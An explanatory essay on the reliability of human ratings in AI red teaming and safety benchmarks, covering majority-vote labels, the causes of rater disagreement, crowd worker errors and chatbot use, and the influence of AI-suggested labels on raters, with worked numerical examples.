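# How reliable are human ratings in AI red teaming and safety benchmarks?

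## How human ratings become a safety score

Developers and outside researchers test AI systems for safety by sending them requests that a well-behaved system should refuse or handle with care. A person, or software that learned from people's judgments, then decides whether each answer is harmful. A few thousand of these decisions together give a percentage that developers publish and that customers and policymakers use to compare systems, but people often disagree about what is harmful.

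Most of these percentages come from red teaming or from safety benchmarks. *Red teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find out what makes it misbehave. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that red teamers traditionally looked for qualitative findings, such as which weaknesses a system has, but now increasingly report numbers. A *safety benchmark* is a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed procedure for judging the answers, so that testers can compare systems on equal terms. One of the largest is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its first full version has 24,000 English prompts in twelve hazard categories (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). Prompts from red teaming often end up in benchmarks.

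### Which evaluations need human judgement

Some safety tests need little human judgment. In a simulated network attack, people choose the target and the time limit, but a program can check whether the AI system copied a file from the target machine.

Somebody has to read the text to decide whether a joke demeans a religious group or whether a reply to a desperate teenager encourages self-harm. The same goes for bias, sexual or violent content, and bad advice. A written rule can make the decision much narrower. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, Ghosh and colleagues have raters check only whether an answer gives advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, not whether the advice is accurate. But most of AILuminate's categories depend on words such as "encourage" and "endorse", which leave more to the rater's judgment.

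Ratings also depend on what the rater knows. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as Attack Success?* that a person who can program can judge whether a piece of code would work, but may accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

### From a prompt to an item

Suppose a red teamer types, "My flatmate keeps eating my food. What can I put in it to teach him a lesson?" The model replies that poisoning someone is dangerous and illegal, then suggests mixing in a very hot chilli sauce. The prompt and answer together make one *item* that people will judge. In other evaluations, an item is a whole conversation, or an image with the prompt that produced it. *N* is the number of items.

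The choice of attacker shapes an item before anyone rates it. In the DICES dataset of chatbot conversations (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*), the people talking to the chatbot were told to provoke it into an unsafe answer. MLCommons bought the AILuminate prompts from three suppliers, who wrote for two imagined kinds of user, one who asks directly for something harmful and one who knows a little about safety measures and hides the request in a misleading story. Neither is an expert attacker, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get a substantially higher share of unsafe answers from it.

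Chance also plays a part, because language models generate text with some randomness and the same prompt can produce a different answer on the next run. If the model had only suggested a lock for the fridge, the red teamer would have had an item that few people would object to.

### Who rates, and what they judge

A *rater* is a person who judges items for safety; many papers use the word "annotator" instead. The *rater pool* is everyone who provides ratings for a dataset or an evaluation, and *K* is the number of ratings each item receives. Pool size and K can differ widely. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, the pool has six people and K is three.

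Most annotation tasks collect three to five ratings per item, according to Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023). Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, put the usual number at one to five but argue that reliable results often take more than ten.

Suppose the chilli item goes to *policy raters*, who are trained to apply a written safety policy and set aside their personal views. Ghosh and colleagues ask for this, and their guidance allows a model to give generic, widely known information unless the user shows malicious intent. Everybody knows that chilli burns, so the answer might pass, but "teach him a lesson" might count as malice. The policy narrows the question from harm to intent, but two conscientious policy raters can still disagree about intent.

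Other researchers want raters' personal views. *Pluralistic data collection* means gathering and keeping ratings from people of different backgrounds, without assuming that one view is correct. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate images, and collected at least 20 ratings per image. Such projects respond to a complaint, repeated in *PluriHarms* (2026), that older methods treat disagreement as noise and average it away. Some benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) regard low agreement among raters as a persistent problem, while others regard it as a natural feature of the task.

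A benchmark can also combine the two approaches. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multicultural benchmark, uses raters from different regions, who consult written standards on safety and cultural appropriateness in borderline cases.

The wording of the task matters as much as the choice of raters. A designer can ask raters to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", add an "unsure" option, or use a scale. Rastogi and colleagues used a five-point scale and asked each rater how harmful they found the content and how harmful they thought others would find it. The two answers can differ, since a rater who laughs at the chilli suggestion might still expect the flatmate to mind.

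Raters may also judge more than they were asked to. According to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), raters in the DICES data judged the entire exchange, although the task covered only the chatbot's last reply. This would matter for the chilli item, where the request sounds more hostile than the answer.

### Five votes and one label

Five raters now judge the item. Three call it unsafe, because the answer helps someone hurt a person who does not know what he is eating. Two call it safe, because the model warned against real harm and chilli sauce is an ordinary ingredient. The evaluators record the majority answer, "unsafe", and treat it as correct. This answer is called the *reference label*, or gold label. Majority voting is common. MLCommons applied it to three ratings per item in both *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024)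 and AILuminate, and *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) uses it with three experts.

The label can depend on which raters are picked. Suppose the pool has 20 raters, 12 of whom consider the answer unsafe and 8 safe, and none of them ever changes their mind. The five raters then matched the pool's 60% to 40% split exactly. Of the 15,504 ways to pick five raters from the pool, 10,912 give a majority for "unsafe" and 4,592 give a majority for "safe". A second random draw of five therefore has about a 30% chance of reversing the label, even though no rater has made a mistake. With three raters instead of five, the chance is about 34%.

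Anyone who later opens the dataset cannot see how the whole pool would have voted. Even if 12 of the 20 raters in the pool considered the answer safe and only 8 considered it unsafe, about 24% of random five-rater draws would still produce a 3 to 2 vote for "unsafe".

Splits this close are not rare. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) collected 40 ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations. In around a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" each received 15 to 25 votes. The invented pool, scaled up to 40 people, would vote 24 to 16, which is within that range.

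Evaluators also have to choose a rule for merging votes. They could call an item unsafe if even one rater objects, to miss as little harm as possible, or only if all raters object, to avoid false alarms. Under the second rule, the chilli item would count as safe on the same ratings. When there are more than two labels, three raters can give three different answers. *AURA-Eval* passed unresolved cases to separate reviewers for a final decision.

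A majority vote also hides how close the result was. Korn and Welty illustrate this with two items whose votes split differently but get the same label. A 3-to-2 vote and a 5-to-0 vote both become "unsafe", and the dataset no longer shows that two people disagreed with the majority on the first item. Some researchers therefore publish *disaggregated ratings*, which include every rating and an identifier for the rater who gave it. Other people can then merge the ratings by a different rule or leave them separate.

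### From labels to a rate

The last step is a division. For a benchmark, Ghosh and colleagues compute the *violation rate*, which is the share of answers that break the policy:

violation rate = unsafe answers ÷ all answers × 100%

If a system gives 200 answers and 30 of them are labelled "unsafe", its violation rate is 15%. Changing one of those labels to "safe" would lower the rate only to 14.5%. Across a whole dataset, some labels will flip to "safe" and others to "unsafe", but these changes may not cancel out.

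Rating errors cancel out only if the contested answers lean equally toward "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 answers are contested, and that the full pool of 20 raters would vote 12 to 8 for "safe" on each. The full pool would label none of them unsafe, but panels of five would label about 30 unsafe, which adds three percentage points to the violation rate. Small errors like this matter more when the threshold is strict. AILuminate's top grade allows at most 0.1% violating answers, or 12 in a set of 12,000.

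Red teamers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts whose result counts as unsafe. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 report one. The rate is calculated by the same division as before, but all the answers are responses to attacks. It therefore includes harmful answers that the system would have given without the attack. To account for this, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) test each request twice in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, once in plain form and once inside a jailbreak, a prompt built to get around a system's safeguards. Across eight systems, 11.08% of answers to the plain requests and 18.65% of answers to the jailbreaks were unsafe, so the attacks added about 7.6 percentage points.

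When judges score on a scale, someone must also decide which scores count as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to the same set of 1-to-5 scores from an automated judge. A cutoff of 3 gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%.

### What else the ratings are for

People seldom read every answer in a large test, because it would take too long and cost too much. Only 13 of the 76 papers in the review by Wan and colleagues used human annotation. An *automated judge*, a classifier or language model that rates items in place of people, does most of the rating. These judges still depend on human ratings. For AILuminate, three people rated each item in a sample of answers. MLCommons used the majority labels to train a group of language models as judges, and those models produce the published score. MLCommons also uses human ratings to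 check how often the models are wrong.

A doubtful label can therefore cause errors well beyond its own dataset. If the raters had voted the chilli item "safe", a judge trained on that label would be slightly more likely to pass similar advice from every system it later graded. Checking the judge against labels from the same raters might not reveal the problem, since those labels would share the same bias.

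Such a judge can be based on ratings from a small number of people. Maple and colleagues chose and calibrated theirs using 859 human-labelled answers. Nine people rated the first 40. After finding high agreement on whether an answer was unsafe, the team had a single reviewer rate the remaining 819 (K = 1).

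## Rater error, unclear items and real differences of opinion

Three raters called the chilli answer unsafe and two called it safe, but the votes alone don't show why they disagreed. One rater may have misread the answer, or all five may have read it carefully and disagreed about practical jokes. Evaluators would want to correct a misreading, but considered opinions may be what they set out to collect.

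### Four causes of disagreement

A *slip* is an answer that the rater would take back on a second look. For example, a rater in a hurry might see the word "poisoning" and click "unsafe" without reading the rest.

An item can also lack context. The raters do not know whether the flatmates constantly play tricks on each other, or whether the one who steals food has a stomach ulcer. Each rater has to guess, and their guesses differ.

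Sometimes the instruction can be read two ways. If a policy forbids answers that help a user harm someone, raters have to decide whether making someone's mouth burn for ten minutes counts as harm.

The remaining cause of disagreement is a difference in values or experience. Two raters can know the same facts and interpret the policy the same way, yet still disagree about whether a thief deserves the chilli.

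These causes of disagreement also need different remedies. Evaluators can reduce rater error with training and checks, and can fix unclear items by supplying missing context or rewriting the instructions. These fixes don't settle differences in values, so somebody has to decide whose view counts. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* makes a similar argument with three categories: operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism.

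Its examples from the DICES conversations show how hard it can be to sort disagreements by cause. Some raters marked the chatbot's reply unsafe when it changed the subject instead of objecting to what the user had said. Others disliked friendly follow-up questions, which invited the user to continue with a harmful topic. The experts' reference label in these examples was "safe". The authors treat both patterns as policy ambiguity, because the policy did not say whether changing the subject was enough. But the raters could also have disagreed about whether a chatbot should challenge a bigot, which is a difference in values. The authors concede that the line between ambiguity and values is blurry, because clarifying a vague rule requires choosing between values.

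It can also be hard to tell a rater's slip from the effect of an unclear instruction. If one rater judges the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply, it is probably a slip, but if a third of the raters do it, unclear instructions are a more likely cause.

### A joke, a slur and a home remedy

Suppose a user asks for a joke about priests, and the model replies that confession is a loyalty card for sinners. A devout rater votes "unsafe" and an atheist votes "safe". Their disagreement may reflect different values, and *PluriHarms* lists edgy humour among the subjects on which people with different values may diverge. If the policy bans content that "demeans a religious group", the raters may also disagree about whether mocking a practice demeans the people who follow it. Context could matter too, because the user might be writing for a parish newsletter.

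Raters depend much more on context when a slur is used inside the group it targets. Someone who sees a single line of chat cannot tell whether the speaker belongs to the group, and a rater from outside it may not know that members use the word as a greeting. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a related finding that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A rater who mistakes a dialect for hostility might change her answer once someone explains the usage. If she knows the usage and still thinks nobody should say the word, her rating reflects an opinion that some members of the group may share. According to Röttger and colleagues, targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech ratings but did not eliminate it.

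The home remedy is the hardest of the three. A model tells a user to put butter on a burn, which is bad advice that many people believe. Five raters who grew up with it could all vote "safe". They would be wrong because of a shared belief rather than a slip, so they would agree with each other and give the same answer tomorrow. If one of the five were a nurse who knew the advice was bad, the other four would still outvote the nurse.

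The DICES data contain a milder case, in which a chatbot's reply could be read as medical advice to drink tea for a cough. College-educated raters as a group labelled it unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less labelled it safe. Tea is unlikely to hurt anyone, so the groups may have disagreed mainly about whether a chatbot should give medical advice at all.

### The argument for keeping disagreement

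In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue against forcing raters to agree. They asked raters which relation a medical sentence expressed between two terms, such as a drug and a disease.

Most datasets are built on the assumption that every item has one correct answer. If so, two raters who answer differently cannot both be right, and high agreement is a sign of good data.

Aroyo and Welty reject this assumption for questions of interpretation. In one of their examples, raters read a sentence saying that kidney patients who received gadolinium agents show signs of a disease. Some raters thought the sentence expressed a cause, others a side effect. Both readings are reasonable, and most experts could not tell the two relations apart either.

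If several answers can be reasonable, then the spread of answers carries information about the item. Raters all agreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split over one which mentions that, with antibiotics in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Aroyo and Welty put the split down to a vague sentence and not to careless raters. They compute a clarity score from the votes, which for raters who each pick one label comes to:

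clarity = votes for the most popular label ÷ √(sum of the squared votes for each label)

A unanimous item scores 1. The chilli item, with its 3-to-2 vote, scores 3 ÷ √(9 + 4), or about 0.83, so evaluators could give it less weight than a unanimous one.

Pushing raters towards agreement can make data worse. Aroyo and Welty describe guidelines that required raters to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere "to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as placing her in the capital. Raters who followed the rule would agree on an answer that some of them might not believe.

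Aroyo and Welty conclude that researchers should collect many answers per item and keep the whole distribution. They still remove bad raters, whom they define as people who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other rater. They set aside the vaguest sentences first, so that raters aren't penalized for having been assigned many of them. However, a nurse would also meet this definition if everyone else in the pool believed that butter treats burns, even though the nurse would be right.

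Later work, known as *perspectivism*, extends the argument from the meaning of sentences to moral and social judgments. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for differences that arise because raters genuinely disagree, because the question is subjective, or because more than one answer is plausible. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed work published at seven research venues between 2020 and 2025, and they call the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise a "consensus trap". Perspectivists also argue that a majority vote can be unfair because it can erase the views of a minority, even when that minority is consistent and well informed.

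This argument is partly persuasive. If an item has several reasonable answers, a single label leaves something out. But it does not follow that every answer is reasonable, or that most disagreement in a given dataset comes from raters' values. Aroyo and Welty also go further than they need to when they claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. A consensus that butter is good for burns would not make it so. Their own argument depends in places on some readings of a sentence being wrong, as when they criticise medical experts who saw a causal relation in a sentence that did not state one, because the experts already knew the relation to be true.

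### Asking for a view or applying a rule

A company that runs a chatbot has to either allow the chilli answer or block it, even when raters disagree about it. Röttger and colleagues therefore want dataset creators to decide in advance whether raters should give their own views (*descriptive* annotation, as in pluralistic data collection) or apply one written rule (*prescriptive* annotation, as policy raters do).

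To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and judged whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

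| What raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Question about their own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Question about the criteria, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Question about the criteria, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines greatly improved agreement among raters, while a short definition had no effect. The posts that divided the control group also did not differ systematically from those that divided the personal-view group, so the control group's members were probably giving their own opinions rather than applying the definition. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), which used 400 tweets from the same original collection, also found much better agreement once raters had specific criteria.

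Aroyo and Welty would object that such agreement is artificial, but for some purposes that does not matter. If a company wants to know whether its model follows company policy, the policy defines the right answer, and a disagreement means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. People can also criticize a written rule in a way they cannot criticize the unstated preferences of 20 raters. But the 93.7% figure shows only that people can apply a rule in the same way, not that they agree with it.

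To learn how the public in a particular country would receive the chatbot, researchers have to ask members of that public for their own views and treat their disagreement as part of the result. Röttger and colleagues warn that this takes dozens or hundreds of raters per item. They advise most strongly against leaving open whether raters should give their own views or apply a set standard, because the resulting labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor judgments against a standard.

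Enforcing one standard also has drawbacks. No set of rules covers every case, even one as long as the 300-page guidelines for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021, so raters use their own judgment for the rest. Someone also has to write the rules, which can leave other people without a say in them.

Some questions about harm have a correct answer regardless of what raters think, such as whether butter makes a burn worse or whether a stated dose of a drug is lethal. Evaluators need evidence or a qualified expert to answer them. Alternatively, they can avoid such questions with a rule like AILuminate's on disclaimers. Raters can apply that rule reliably without medical training, but a model that recommends butter and adds a disclaimer would pass.

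Experts do not always agree either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of AI safety testing in mental health, describes the reasons for experts' disagreement as "framework-based and normative". For example, one clinician might want a chatbot to name a crisis line at once, while another might worry that this would end the conversation. People can also agree widely on a moral question that no measurement could settle. In a survey that Röttger and colleagues cite, people in all eight countries saw support for mass murder as very harmful, but their views on sexually explicit language varied strongly.

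### How to tell the causes apart

Evaluators can check for slips by asking raters to rate the same item again. If a rater's answer changes, one of the two answers may have been a slip. If it stays the same, a slip is less likely. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that this check is especially useful for subjective questions. Two people may have different favourite ice creams, but each should name the same flavour when asked again. Researchers seldom report this check, according to a systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023).

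This check can miss errors, because a rater with a false belief about burns will give the same wrong answer each time. A rater may also change an answer without having made a mistake. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) notes that hate speech labels depend on raters' emotional and moral reactions, and that human judgments are rarely consistent over time.

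Asking raters for their reasons can reveal that they misread an item or didn't know a word. But this takes time, and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* cites psychological research showing that people often cannot accurately report how they reached a decision. Reasons can also reveal disagreement between raters who chose the same label. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), people judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. In about 13% of the data, raters who chose the same label had understood the text differently.

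*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* infers each rater's rule from their votes instead of relying on stated reasons. The authors described 350 DICES conversations by plain features, such as "the chatbot changes the subject". They then fitted a simple rule to each of 123 raters' votes and compared it with a rule fitted to the experts' labels. This comparison revealed the objections to changed subjects and follow-up questions. In a test, the method also recovered the difference between two language models acting as raters, one instructed to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe. The method locates a disagreement, but a person still has to decide whether it comes from a misunderstanding or a conviction.

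Raters can also show how sure they are by marking a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score, as they did in *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023). The average width of the ranges measures how ambiguous the item is. Disagreement is high when the ranges overlap less than chance would predict from their widths.

Suppose two people rate the chilli answer for harm, each giving a range of scores they would accept on a scale from 0 to 1. If their ranges are 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8, both are fairly sure and they disagree. The average width of the ranges is 0.2, and the disagreement score is also 0.2. If their ranges are instead 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9, the average width rises to 0.7 and the disagreement score falls to about −0.16. In this case, both people are unsure and could use more context, but they don't oppose each other.

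Chen and Zhang then tried a remedy for each problem on 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Adding the context they had first withheld lowered ambiguity by 25.7% for the most ambiguous tenth of the comments. Guidelines that other raters had worked out in discussion lowered disagreement by 11.2% for the most disputed tenth. But each tenth was only five comments, and items chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when rated again, even without a remedy. When every comment came with context, overall disagreement rose by 3.5%, possibly because some of the earlier agreement came from raters guessing.

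Clarifying the instruction and collecting new ratings may not show whether the wording was at fault. A detailed rule also hides differences in values, because raters stop reporting their own views. In the Röttger experiment, agreement would have risen whether the personal-view group had disagreed about what "hateful" means or about hate itself. A better test would narrow the question but still ask for a personal view. For example, evaluators could ask the five raters, "Is it wrong to trick someone into eating something that burns for ten minutes?" If the raters remain split, the word "harm" was not the main problem.

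### The same questions four months later

*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, by Aroyo and colleagues, reports on a rating task run twice, four months apart. Raters in India and the United States answered 24 safety questions about each chatbot conversation, plus one question about whether the conversation made sense. The 96 raters in each round gave 990,000 answers, at 40 ratings per question. Only 19 people took part in both rounds.

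Eleven of the 19 raters contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Aroyo and colleagues do not say how many answers each person repeated, but the maximum was 24,750 (990 conversations with 25 questions each), so this rater changed at least about 13% of the repeated answers. If the rater had an average workload of about 10,300 answers a round, the share would be at least 31%. The other eight raters contradicted themselves fewer than ten times, though some may have repeated few items. The study shows that serious inconsistency occurs, but it cannot show how common it is, because it had only 19 raters and 14 of them came from one of the two recruitment platforms. Aroyo and colleagues also did not establish whether raters had made mistakes or changed their minds.

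To compare regions, the authors counted how many answers differed between each pair of raters who rated the same conversation. American raters agreed significantly more with other Americans than with Indian raters. The abstract also calls the difference between the two recruitment platforms significant, but according to the results section it was not.

Indian and American raters may have read the chatbot's English or the safety questions differently, which could produce a regional difference like this even if their values were the same. Random mistakes could also produce part of the pattern. If one group made more of them, its members would disagree more with everybody, including each other, and the more careful group would look as if it shared an outlook. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to "distinguish good from bad disagreement".

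### PluriHarms and what predicts disagreement

Most safety datasets contain many clear-cut items, which are of little use for studying disagreement. *PluriHarms* deliberately concentrates on borderline ones. It describes prompts along two axes, from benign to harmful and from agreement to disagreement. The researchers started with 5,692 prompts from an existing benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely harmless to plainly harmful. The versions about locks, for example, range from asking how a lock works to asking how to pick one quickly without leaving a trace.

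Other models then labelled the resulting 62,612 prompts by the harmful actions, effects and human values involved. A search algorithm picked 150 of them to cover many subjects, with 64% from the middle three of the 11 harm levels. Nobody had rated the prompts yet, so the algorithm could not select for measured disagreement. The authors expected people to disagree most about the middle of the range, and used the ratings to check.

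The researchers recruited 108 people in the United States and excluded eight who failed attention checks. The remaining 100 each rated all 150 prompts, which gave 15,000 ratings. For each prompt, they imagined that an AI assistant had answered helpfully and rated from 0 to 100 how much harm the answer could cause in the real world, relying on their own values and judgment. This is a descriptive task, but it also requires raters to predict the effects of an answer. Two people with identical values could rate a prompt about picking locks differently because one thinks criminals already know how to do it.

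The ratings roughly followed the intended harm levels, with a correlation of 0.59. Raters disagreed most about moderately to fairly harmful prompts (levels 0.4 to 0.8). One of the most disputed prompts asked which tools the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm, a question that could come from a nurse or from someone in danger.

Features of the prompts accounted for 27% of the variation in ratings. People gave higher ratings to prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime, and lower ratings to prompts involving psychological or social harm. This mostly explains why some prompts score higher than others, but it cannot explain why two people rate the same prompt differently, so the authors also examined the raters' traits.

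Traits alone accounted for only 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Frequent users of social media and people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Some traits also mattered more for certain prompts. For example, political affiliation affected how strongly people reacted to possible harm to children. These effects were statistically significant but small, so knowing a rater's background does little to predict how that person will rate a given prompt.

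Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers could not measure how much of the remaining variation came from slips, but another of their experiments gives a hint. They gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict the same person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when given the group's average ratings instead. If people differed only through random slips, their own past ratings should not have helped. Raters therefore differ in some lasting way, although part of the difference could be a habit of using the scale, since someone who always moves the slider ten points further than everyone else would also be predictable.

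## Where errors in crowd ratings come from

Many safety raters are crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific. Evaluators rarely meet them and often see only their clicks. Evaluators have the most control over two of the four causes of disagreement, slips and unclear instructions, because both depend on how evaluators pay, instruct and equip raters.

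### Haste and identical answers

A rater who earns a fixed fee per item can double her hourly pay by spending half as long on each one. Some raters speed up until they stop reading. They then guess at random or give the same answer every time, according to *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024).

Careless raters who click at random pull every item towards an even split, while those who always click the same answer make every item look safer, or more dangerous, than it is. Suppose that 60% of careful raters would call an answer unsafe, and that 15% of the pool is careless. Aroyo and colleagues removed about that share from part of the DICES data (19 of 123 raters), for reasons such as suspiciously fast work or identical answers. If the careless raters click at random, the share of "unsafe" votes falls only from 60% to 58.5%. If they always click "safe", it falls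 to 51%, and the majority vote of a small panel is then little better than chance.

### Fatigue, distress, pay and instructions

The evidence on fatigue is weak. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that raters speed up over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session, which could be due to practice rather than tiredness. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language. Its results suggest that fatigue changes labels, but the study did not test this directly. Evaluators could test it by giving each rater the items in a different random order, then comparing the ratings an item receives early in a session with those it receives late.

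Safety raters may also spend hours reading about abuse or suicide. A distressed rater might skim the worst items, or rate mild ones as harmless after seeing several severe ones. It is hard to say how large these effects are.

Low pay and short deadlines reward speed, but it is unclear how much raising pay would help. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered trial, due to end in December 2026, of whether survey payments and bonuses change the number of automated or AI-assisted answers. Pay per task is probably not the whole explanation. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid $1.25 for the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk, and got far worse data from MTurk.

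Instructions have a clearer effect. Detailed guidelines greatly improved agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, though partly because raters set their own opinions aside. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) cites an analysis of a widely used dataset in which some retweets of the same tweet had different labels. Because the text was identical, vague instructions, different raters or mistakes could explain the difference.

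### Raters who use a chatbot

A rater can paste an item into a chatbot and submit its answer instead of their own judgment. Raters who use the same chatbot will then agree with each other for that reason alone.

Estimates of how often crowd workers use language models vary widely. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used one to summarise scientific abstracts. Xu and Malkin recorded what participants copied and pasted during a survey on drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, anyone who pasted at least once per open question, and anyone who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses,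 so some of them may have been working together.

Other researchers have seen the same problem but measured it less closely. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evident chatbot text in up to 45% of submissions to studies by its authors' own lab. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing AI-generated answers. The others may have had honest workers, or may not have checked for AI-generated text.

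Prolific reports a much lower figure from its own research. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the company's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, compared with around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The study focused mainly on software that completes a survey by itself, so it does not contradict a higher figure for people who paste in a chatbot's text. Prolific has a financial interest in the result, and a critic of the study points out that outside researchers cannot check the tool.

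All these estimates depend on written answers, whereas most safety ratings are clicks. The survey by Xu and Malkin suggests that chatbot use in written answers may be a poor guide to chatbot use in clicked ones. It included a multiple-choice question to check that people had read a paragraph. Three current chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Many of the suspected users had probably used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest without reading. Chatbot text is therefore good evidence that a rater was careless, but it does not show that a chatbot chose the ratings. It remains unknown how often crowd workers let chatbots choose safety labels.

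Preventing crowd workers from using AI is difficult. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody for using it, but the sample was too small to show that the request had worked. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* cites a study in which up to 24% of participants used a language model after being asked not to. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% of the responses were useless. For example, one reply to a question about data policy was "traffic jam".

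### Suggested labels from an AI

Evaluators sometimes show raters labels proposed by a language model and ask them to correct the mistakes, hoping to save time while keeping a person in charge.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how a language model's suggestions affect crowd ratings, using 410 crowd workers and a subjective task that did not concern safety. In the main experiment, five raters per excerpt assigned themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, to 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid. Some raters worked unaided. Others saw labels proposed by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted in the form.

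When raters did not see GPT-4's suggested labels, the majority chose 40% of them. When raters saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87%, even when told that an AI had made them. The number of excerpts labeled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19, so a researcher studying the conversations would have reached a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

Raters who saw the suggestions took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds for unaided raters, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also felt more confident. They failed comprehension checks about as often as unaided raters, so an evaluator who relied on those checks would not have noticed a problem.

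Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels to grade GPT-4. They calculated its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model assigns wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 on average against those of the unaided raters, but the same labels scored 0.79 against those of raters who had seen its suggestions.

Some of the suggestions may have been good ones that unaided raters had overlooked. The excerpts have no independent answer key, so the experiment cannot rule this out. Even so, labels that a model has influenced cannot serve as an independent check on that model. This also applies to a safety benchmark if raters see the automated judge's verdict before giving their own.

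### Sixteen questions and one verdict

Careful raters can still produce bad labels if the form magnifies small slips. Suppose that a form has 16 questions about different kinds of harm, and that an item counts as unsafe if the rater answers "yes" to any of them. DICES used a form of this type. Suppose too that the item is harmless, and that a rater accidentally clicks "yes" on each question 2% of the time, independently of the other questions. The chance of getting through the form without a slip is

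0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72

so the rater marks about 28% of harmless items as unsafe. With 24 questions, the number in the larger DICES collection, the figure would be 38%.

Mistaken "no" answers matter much less. If an item is harmful on exactly one question, the rater marks it safe only by missing that question and answering the other 15 correctly. If the rater also misses a true "yes" 2% of the time, this happens for about 1.5% of such items (0.02 × 0.98¹⁵). The two kinds of error therefore do not cancel out, and the violation rate rises.

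A majority vote removes only some of these errors. If five such raters judge each item, about 13% of harmless items still receive at least three "unsafe" votes. If the form had a single question with the same 2% slip rate, fewer than one in 10,000 harmless items would receive that many.

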